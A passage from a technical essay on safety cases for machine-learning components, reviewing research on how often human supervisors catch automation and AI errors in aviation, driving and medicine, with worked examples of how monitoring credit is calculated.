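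Koopman criticizes using such records as evidence about a machine that will later operate alone. The same filter also causes trouble for developers who want to count a supervisor. Suppose a network errs once in 1,000 cases and a supervisor catches nine errors in ten, so the company's records show one incident in 10,000 cases. If the developer takes that as the network's error rate and then credits the supervisor with a tenfold reduction, the safety case will show one incident in 100,000. This counts the supervisor twice and makes the figure ten times too low.

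A second difficulty is that the supervisor's miss rate can depend on the network's error rate. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the test driver and the car as one system, whose failures include the product of the car's failure rate and the driver's rate of unsuccessful responses. They argue that the driver's task becomes harder as the car improves, since a person who rarely has to act tends to lose focus. To use invented figures, if a car errs once in 100 situations and the driver misses 5% of those errors, there are 5 failures in 10,000 situations. If an improved car errs once in 1,000 but the driver misses 50%, there are still 5. A miss rate from an early, error-prone version therefore cannot be carried over to a later one.

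A supervisor can still be useful. Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to supervised driving is that the person can intervene effectively when necessary. Koopman and Osyk's proposed safety case for road testing relies on supervisors, provided that they are alert, manage failures adequately and face a pattern of failures that a person can realistically supervise.

The best reply to the objection is that a modest credit is still worth having if it has been measured. The person in the first worked example stops 455 of every 1,000 errors, which would matter a great deal to the people those errors would have hurt. A developer can also remove much of the filter by recording corrections as well as incidents, and by later checking a sample of outputs against a trusted reference to find errors that nobody noticed. If the sample contained 1,000 real errors and people had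 missed 545 of them, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below about 58%, which supports a reduction by a factor of 1.7.

Modest claims also take far fewer trials to support. Five independent trials without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that people miss no more than half of the errors. Showing that they miss no more than one in a thousand would take 2,995 such trials. The trials would still have to use realistic errors and unsuspecting people, but a company could afford to run five that way.

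A factor of 1.7 rarely changes a rating. The pressure vessel described earlier needed its shutdown function to reduce risk by a factor of 200, which required SIL 2. Crediting the human check with a factor of 1.7 would lower that to about 118, which is still SIL 2. If the starting figure had been 150, the credit would lower it to about 88, and SIL 1 would be enough. A reviewer should ask to see the trial data when a case is this close to a boundary.

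## How often people catch the errors of a system they monitor

Most of the miss rates in the worked examples so far were invented. Researchers have measured real ones in laboratories, airliners and cars, and found that human monitoring ranges from very good to almost useless. The people they studied were mostly monitoring conventional software or each other, so the figures show how well people monitor in general.

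### Complacency in the laboratory

Psychologists call it complacency when a person checks an automated system less than the task requires because the system usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Each person spent four half-hour sessions steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, and the person had to catch those. For some people the software was equally reliable throughout, and for others it switched between a more reliable and a less reliable setting every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose software had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the people whose software varied.

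Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail for 24 people, who were probably among the 40. Four gauges produced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The software caught 14 of them at its better setting and 9 at its worse one. The person had ten seconds to press a key for each malfunction the software missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

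After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80% of its failures. The detection rate of people with the steady software stayed low. It was no better when the software missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes than when it missed two, which surprised the researchers. They think people form a fixed opinion of a device that always behaves the same way, then stop examining it. When the steady software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, its users' detection rate rose but stayed below the other group's.

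The simulator also gave people no sign that they had missed a malfunction. A gauge went back to normal at once if the person responded correctly, but it also did so after ten seconds if nobody responded. Errors in service often go unnoticed in the same way. For example, a pilot who accepts a slightly wasteful altitude may never find out that it was wasteful.

A developer could claim a miss rate just under 20% from the better group's result, cutting errors about fivefold. But even with the software at its better setting, people in this experiment met a failure every five minutes. If a learned component erred once in 100,000 flight hours, its failures would be about a million times rarer. A pilot who flew 900 hours a year for 30 years would have roughly a one-in-four chance of ever meeting one. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even with software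 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

Some laboratory evidence is favourable. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had nothing to do except monitor detected malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of the software's reliability. In the 1992 experiment, both groups also detected malfunctions well during practice, when they did the whole job by hand. The participants could evidently read the gauges, and they missed malfunctions when other work competed for their attention and they believed that something else was monitoring the gauges. Complacency does not always appear. In a simulated air traffic control task, people detected conflicts between aircraft at least as well with a computer aid that occasionally missed conflicts as they did without it.

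According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, both novices and experts become complacent, and simple practice does not fix it. This matters because developers sometimes object that laboratory volunteers are not professionals.

### What airline crews catch

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat. He wrote down every deviation from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small, and whether either pilot noticed it. He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, and the crews caught or at least discussed 18% of them.

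That average covers very different kinds of deviation.

| Deviation | Observed | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a required verification | 113 | 1 | 1% |
| Using a checklist as a to-do list instead of a check on work already done | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| Making a required callout late or not at all | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Setting up aircraft systems wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
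| Mistakes on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that the difference may arise because some errors have more noticeable consequences than others. A wrong autopilot setting can make the aircraft turn the wrong way, and a controller who hears a wrong reply will usually query it, but an omitted verification leaves no trace. A plausible but wrong number from a learned component is more like the omitted verification, because it is hard to notice unless something else in the cockpit reacts to it.

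Even the best figure in the table gives only modest support to a claim. If crews missed 4 of 18 autopilot mistakes, the developer could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was below about 44%. This bound assumes the 18 cases were independent and typical, which nobody can check.

The overall figure of 18% probably understates how well crews notice errors. Berman recorded trivial deviations as well as serious ones, and he could not tell deliberate shortcuts from mistakes. A pilot may also notice a colleague's deviation and say nothing, because pointing out every small lapse makes for a tense cockpit. Captains who were monitoring caught 28% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12%, and part of that gap may be reluctance to correct a superior. Pilots have less reason to stay silent about errors when they are monitoring a computer.

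Other researchers have reported higher rates. Dismukes and Berman cite a study by Klinect and colleagues, who found that crews caught 36% of errors in an audit programme that also puts observers on routine flights. Thomas and Petrilli found that crews detected and actively managed 63% of errors in a flight simulator. The corresponding miss rates are 82%, 64% and 37%. The lowest comes from the simulator, where a developer would normally run a trial. Simulators do not fully reproduce the pressures of ordinary flying, so a developer should expect a higher miss rate in service.

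A safety case that relies on pilots to catch a machine's errors needs the share of existing errors that pilots miss. In this study, that share was far larger than the rate at which pilots made errors themselves. Crews have so many opportunities to deviate from procedure that Dismukes and Berman put the error rate per opportunity at probably well under 1%. A developer could make monitoring look much more reliable by quoting that rate instead.

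On the 31 flights that the researchers examined for consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. For example, pilots often left out the required call at 1,000 feet before their target altitude, and the autopilot levelled off correctly anyway. The call matters when someone has entered the wrong altitude, though, and pilots might omit it then too. Another 9% of deviations put the aircraft into a state that the crew did not want, such as a wrong speed or heading. During 11 approaches that did not meet the airline's stability criteria, the monitoring pilot omitted required calls, and eight of these approaches were still unstable beyond the last point for correcting them.

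Dismukes and Berman report that experienced pilots in a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens commonly failed to notice when the automation changed mode. The display showed each change, but pilots had to look at it.

A warning may not help if the crew misreads it. Before a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus in August 2005, someone had set its cabin pressurisation to manual, apparently during maintenance. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedures and again in two checklists. When the cabin altitude warning sounded, they apparently mistook it for the take-off configuration warning. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people aboard died. The three checks before the alarm were separate only on paper, because the same two people were responsible for all of them.

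Accident statistics are a poor measure of how often people miss errors. The NTSB found that inadequate monitoring or challenging played a part in 84% of the major airline accidents over a 12-year period that it attributed to crew error. An error usually causes an accident only if nobody catches it in time, so this share would be high even if crews caught nearly every error on other flights.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle

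A driver supervising an automated car has one main thing to watch and a strong personal interest in watching it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who each supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act.

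Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues also explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

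On the controllability scale for cars, a success rate of 72% would fall in class C3, the least controllable, since C2 requires at least 90%. This classification is fairly secure, because even allowing for chance at the 95% confidence level, at least 19% of such drivers would fail, nearly twice the share that C2 permits. The comparison is imperfect because some drivers may have thought a garbage bag not worth avoiding, and people may feel safer on a test track than on a road. The car also had a limit that the researchers had explained, rather than a fault, so the case fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262.

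The usual trial with 20 drivers would almost certainly have exposed the problem if it had copied these conditions. If 72% of drivers can cope, the chance that all 20 do is less than 1 in 600. But a developer who triggered the fault in the first few minutes might have seen every driver respond, because they would not yet have learned to trust the car.

The result also weakens the case for relying on a camera that checks where drivers are looking, because such a camera would have rated the 21 drivers as attentive. It can detect that a driver is asleep or using a phone, but not whether someone looking at a stationary car intends to brake.

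Drivers who have taken their hands off the wheel can also notice an error and still correct it badly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which Navarro and colleagues had drivers avoid an obstacle, sometimes after the car had been steering itself. After automatic steering, drivers swerved further and came closer in time to a collision than when they had been driving manually. One explanation is that a driver's eyes normally guide the hands continuously, and this link breaks when the car steers.

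In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partially automated car, people detected fewer hazards as time went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported a high workload, even though the car did the driving. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that minds wander on monotonous drives, and that drivers who have lost track of the situation need time to regain awareness. A sudden failure may not give them enough time.

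In the best-known failure of a professional supervisor, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian crossing the road in the Phoenix area in 2018. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the backup driver, who was there to take over if necessary, was watching television on her phone. The article also reports that investigators of this crash and of crashes with Level 2 systems pointed to drivers' over-reliance on the automation and thought that manufacturers' ability to foresee such misuse deserved more attention.

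These crashes show that supervision can fail completely, but they don't provide a miss rate because nobody counted how often drivers stepped in successfully. The test-track experiments do provide one, and most drivers in them responded in time when an obstacle appeared suddenly after half an hour of reliable automation. Supervision therefore helped, but much less than a developer would need for a C1 or C2 rating.

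### Losing the skill to check

A person who checks a system must be able to recognise a wrong answer without its help, and using the system every day might weaken this ability. Some of the first direct evidence of this from medicine comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a learned system that marks suspected growths on the screen during an examination. The date determined whether the system was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

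Before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This rate is the share of all patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma. The miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If 40% of patients in both periods had at least one, the doctors would have missed 29% of these patients before the system arrived and 44% afterwards. A hospital that had justified a lower rating by measuring the doctors' skill before installation would have relied on a figure that was out of date within months.

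The study has several weaknesses as evidence of lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the system, and each period lasted only three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal effects could also explain the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and a larger share were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were too rare for the comparison to be strong evidence.

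In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without a detection system, then with one, then without it again. They found no significant loss in how often a doctor detected at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the system | After its removal |
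|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The system helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, though three experienced doctors had improved and three had declined. The researchers acknowledge that some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so they could have missed a modest change. They also counted polyps by size, while the Polish team relied on laboratory confirmation of adenomas.

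Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the system on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may therefore regain any lost skill once the system is gone. That would reassure a hospital that switches a system off for good, but it would help much less with a claim for human monitoring, because people monitor a system while it is in service, as in Poland.

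Doctors and the system together can still do better than doctors alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, in which such systems raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital could gain from the system even if its doctors became worse at finding what the system missed. That gain would be a good reason to install it, but a safety case that counts the doctors as an independent check would need data on how often they find the adenomas the system misses.

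### What separates good monitoring from bad

Measured detection rates range from 18% for airline deviations to a little over 80% for the better group in the laboratory. The process industry's factor of ten requires 90% detection, and a step between adjacent severity classes in aviation requires 99%. People whose only task was monitoring may have come closer to these levels, and crews may do better than the averages against errors that trigger a clear alert. A developer who wants more credit than the averages support has to show that the task resembles these favourable cases.

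Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The experiments and observations above suggest more specific conditions.

| Condition | People catch more errors when | People miss more errors when |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The error soon produces something unmistakable, such as a wrong turn or a controller's query | The output looks normal and nothing else reacts |
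| Other work | Monitoring is the only task | They also have to fly, drive or manage other systems |
| The system's record | Its reliability visibly changes | It behaves in the same way for a long time |
| Expectation | They are ready to act themselves | They assume that the system will cope |
| Practice | They regularly do the whole task by hand | They rarely work without the system |
| Feedback | They learn about the errors they missed | Missed errors disappear without a trace |

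Developers can easily arrange some of these conditions by adding an alert, giving the monitoring to someone with no other duties, or telling people afterwards what they missed. The condition on the system's record is harder to arrange, because nobody would make a safety-related component less reliable to keep its supervisor attentive. Monitoring therefore tends to get worse as the component improves. Koopman and Osyk made this argument about test drivers.

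One way round this is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people alternate between ten minutes with one of three tasks automated and ten minutes of doing everything manually. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, at least until they had practised, and their performance showed no lasting drop when they took the automated task back. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because only six people had each task automated and the sessions were short.

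The same experiment shows why people also need to do the task at least sometimes. While in control, the software occasionally drifted or reacted late, and people were supposed to notice this and report it after the session block. They reported 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in the gauges and 25% in the fuel system. They may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them before reporting, but a developer could not claim much credit for human monitoring based on these figures.

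Handing work back to people also brings back their mistakes. If pilots chose the cruising altitude themselves on every tenth flight, they would keep the knowledge they need to judge the network's suggestions, but they would sometimes choose a worse altitude than the network would have. That would waste a little fuel. Other functions, such as spotting other aircraft in haze, are automated because people do them badly. For these, the practice flights could reduce safety by more than the better monitoring improved it.

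## Why the errors of learned models are harder to detect

In most of those experiments, people monitored conventional software, a colleague or a car. A learned component can be harder to monitor because its errors often come with no sign that anything is wrong, and the person may have nothing to compare its output with.

### Errors without symptoms

A broken instrument often looks broken, with a frozen needle or a reading that jumps to an impossible value. The altitude adviser's network runs the same arithmetic on every flight, so a bad suggestion comes out as an ordinary cruising level, such as 39,000 feet when 35,000 would be right. Similarly, a language model's wrong diagnosis can be as grammatical and assured as a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent wording makes readers overconfident, although none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

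Conventional software can also produce plausible wrong numbers, but a user who doubts a result can look up the rule that the program should have followed. For example, a pilot can check a take-off speed against a printed table. A network trained to detect cracks in engine parts has learned only from examples, and nobody has written down which patterns of pixels make a crack. An inspector who disagrees with the network cannot find the step where it went wrong.

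Engineers have more tools than inspectors, but they too need a statement of what the network should do. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins Aerospace engineer, describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network using software that can prove facts about a network across whole ranges of inputs. The network always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction and dangerously close, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The engineers could recognise this as a fault because "turn away" is easy to state, whereas nobody can write a similar rule for "looks like a crack".

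Learned components can also fail without anything breaking. A camera network trained on dry runways may misjudge a wet one because of the reflections, but its processor still works and passes every self-test, so no warning comes on. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found little evidence that learned perception systems can diagnose their own errors. A wet runway may not seem unusual to the pilot either, since people see wet surfaces all the time, so the pilot may get no hint to pay more attention.

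### Confidence in a wrong answer

Many networks attach a confidence score to each output, but the way they compute it limits how well it can reveal errors. A typical classifier divides 100% among the categories it knows. If those are "runway" and "taxiway" and the camera is pointing at a motorway, the classifier still has to divide 100% between them, and it may give 98% to "runway".

Developers can adjust a model's confidence scores so that, over many test cases, outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. This holds for inputs like the test cases. Fenn and colleagues warn that an uncertainty estimate is hard to trust when a model can be confidently wrong, which can happen with unexpected inputs or inputs designed to mislead it.

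If a hospital tells its staff to check only outputs with a confidence below 90%, and 30% of errors have a higher confidence, the staff will miss at least 30% of errors, however good they are.

### Cases that are hard for the person too

The covariance formula showed that a person monitoring a model adds little protection if both fail on the same cases. Two medical experiments from 2026 provide data on this.

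Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone. They then showed each physician the answer of CORA, a language model that cites its sources, and let the physician change their mind. Their counts cover 736 answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 644 | 92 |
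| Physician wrong before seeing CORA's answer | 171 (27%) | 44 (48%) |

Even before seeing the model's answer, the physicians were nearly twice as likely to be wrong when the model was wrong, so trust in the model cannot explain the difference.

The second experiment is in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a learned model, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis with assistance matched the model's wrong one. The diagnosis without assistance had already been wrong in 81 of those 93, so assistance turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times.

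This result should reassure a hospital worried that its pathologists will follow the model blindly, but it weakens a manufacturer's case for counting them as a safeguard, because they missed more than three-quarters of the model's errors. Some of the overlap between their errors and the model's may be due to mistakes in the reference diagnoses, which would make a correct pathologist and a correct model both appear wrong. The rest probably comes from poor samples and rare conditions that are difficult for both.

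### Errors that leave nothing to check

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the aid did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Errors of omission are especially hard for a human monitor to catch because there is no output to examine.

The second project between EASA and Daedalean, which Cima and colleagues describe, used the example of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. If the network draws a box around a cloud, the pilot can look at the cloud and dismiss the alert. If it misses a small aircraft in haze, the screen looks the same as it would if the sky were empty. To find the error, the pilot has to search the whole sky, which is the task the system was meant to help with.

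When an aid flags nothing, people may search less well than they would without it. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection made readers miss cancers that they had identified correctly without help.

### Updates that change the errors

People who use a system for long enough learn where it goes wrong, but the manufacturer can make that knowledge obsolete by retraining the network. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* that even if a network's parameters are frozen, the manufacturer may replace it during the aircraft's life with one trained on data from service.

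Suppose, using invented figures, that the altitude adviser makes 10 errors in 10,000 suggestions, all on very hot days. Pilots know this and miss only one in ten, so one error gets through. An update reduces the total to 8 errors. Two are still on hot days, but six now occur when the aircraft is unusually heavy, where pilots do not expect them and miss half. On average, 3.2 errors now get through. The update has cut the network's errors by a fifth but made the aircraft about three times as likely to fly at a bad altitude.

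Trials of the pilots with the old network would not reveal this. Agogino and colleagues leave open how engineers should set or adjust the criticality of learned components.

### The cost of checking

A cross-check needs a second source of the answer, and some learned components are used because no other source is available in time. Suppose a network on an aircraft predicts in one second where a thunderstorm will be in ten minutes, and a conventional simulation takes an hour. The simulation can show that the network was wrong, but only after the aircraft has passed the storm. The pilots could check the weather radar, but it shows where the storm is now, so they could reject only a very bad prediction.

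Users also become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

Errors are easier to detect in networks that only save memory or computing time, which Cofer separates from networks that interpret images. An older method exists for these tasks, so the developer can check the network against it before the product enters service. If an altitude adviser has four inputs and the developer tries 100 values of each, there are 100 million combinations. If the conventional algorithm takes one second for each, 100 processors can compute them all in about 12 days. Errors could remain between the tested points, but the pilot would have far fewer to catch. Cofer lists such dense testing as a possible tool for simple networks. A developer cannot do the same for aircraft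 detection, because no slower program can reliably determine whether a picture contains an aircraft.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure how people respond to a model's errors by planting some. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each X-ray came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

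| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. Part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, but neither column shows how they graded without suggestions, so the size of that effect is unknown. The system was also imaginary, and users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. Rarer errors might therefore be harder to catch than these were.

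Experience protected people better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. With false alarms from the AI, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. These samples are small, and a false alarm is easier to check than an omission because it points to a place on the scan.

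Two randomised trials tested physicians trained to use AI. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians with the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

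This average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Using the recommendations was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants used them, so the loss among those participants was probably larger.

The second trial, from 2026, tested a remedy, and the section below on displayed uncertainty describes it.

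One weakness of planted errors as evidence is that researchers choose them. Chanda and colleagues' experiment instead used errors that the model, CORA, made on its own. Physicians who had the right answer before they saw CORA's wrong one kept it in 31 of 48 cases, which suggests a miss rate of 35%. But in another 44 cases the physicians were already wrong and stayed wrong, so they stopped only 31 of the model's 92 errors, a miss rate of 66%. A safety case needs the second rate because it covers all the errors, while the first measures only how well people who already know the answer resist bad advice.

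Some of this also applies to advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

### When a person makes the result worse

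A person who checks a model can also reject correct outputs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

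People and the AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. People must have changed more of the AI's right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

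Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that the person spoils. The person's check reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. If the model errs once in 1,000 cases and the person corrects 90% of the errors, the person must spoil fewer than about 1 in 1,100 correct outputs. This condition matters a lot for a diagnosis, where wrongly overruling the model can mean missing a disease. It matters less when rejecting a correct output is mostly harmless, as with the altitude adviser.

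Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the data may contain errors. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, so dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check everything, although this comparison was exploratory.

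Neither analysis measures a miss rate, and most of the tasks were not safety-critical. Still, both give reason not to assume that a person in the loop can only help.

### Do explanations help?

A common remedy is to have the system explain its output, so that the user can spot faulty reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for this remedy. In the study, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the model's diagnosis without reasoning.

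Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses only weakly support their conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or none. The benefit of explanations therefore seems to come mostly from people accepting correct diagnoses. When the model instead listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, radiologists followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

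People can also miss a fault that an explanation clearly shows. Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions, The Hospitalist reports. PSL Hub's summary of the results, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that deliberately biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not reduce the harm. The explanations showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

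Citations can be worse than no explanation, because they look like independent support. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The citations still helped overall, since the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which fits most of these results. For example, a clinician can quickly check a dose against a cited guideline that states the exact dose for the patient's weight, but checking an explanation of why a scan looks like one rare disease and not another takes nearly as much expertise as making the diagnosis.

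Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to the same paper. It does not eliminate over-reliance, since the physicians who abandoned their own correct answers for CORA's had already written those answers down. Both remedies help the person, but the person is still the safeguard, so a developer who relies on these remedies still has to measure the person's miss rate.

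### Does displayed uncertainty help?

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant effect from showing people the AI's confidence, although this ought to direct their attention to doubtful outputs. General warnings do not reliably help either. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when they knew the system was unreliable.

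A more specific signal did better in the 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green-to-red traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

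The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to the model's own confidence. That probably made it more useful, but it may also have made the trial too favourable. The researchers had inserted the errors, so other models could have found them easy to recognise. If ChatGPT had made its own mistake on a rare disease, the other three might have made the same mistake and shown a green light.

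A display like this helps the person decide where to look. If the hospital instead blocks every recommendation that gets a red light, the other models have taken over that part of the safeguard, and the hospital has to show that they are independent of the first model.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector, such as the filter in the runway steering system, checks whether each input matches the training data and blocks those that differ too much. Cima and colleagues consider such a match necessary for any guarantee about performance on new data.

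The detector also makes errors. Fenn and colleagues point out that many detectors are themselves learned components, so they raise the same questions as the networks they monitor. Engineers also find it hard to define the full range of acceptable images for a camera system. In some cases a separate conventional sensor would be better. For example, a light meter could switch off a camera network trained only on daylight images, provided that engineers already know that darkness is the problem.

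Adding a detector also changes which errors the person has to catch. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in a million outputs, 60 on strange-looking scenes and 40 on ordinary ones, and that people miss 20% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| | Errors shown to people | Errors people miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| With a detector that blocks 54 of the 60 strange scenes | 46 | about 33 | 72% |

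The detector removes more than half of the errors, but only a quarter of those that people would have missed, because people were already catching most of the strange ones. Their miss rate then rises because the easy errors are gone, even though they are as good at spotting errors as before. A developer who applied their old miss rate of 44% to the 46 remaining errors would predict about 20 uncaught errors, when the actual number is 33.

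### Run-time assurance

With run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks the learned component during operation and switches to a trusted backup when the component's output is unsafe. This approach extends the automatic monitors described earlier, which only had to disconnect a faulty function.

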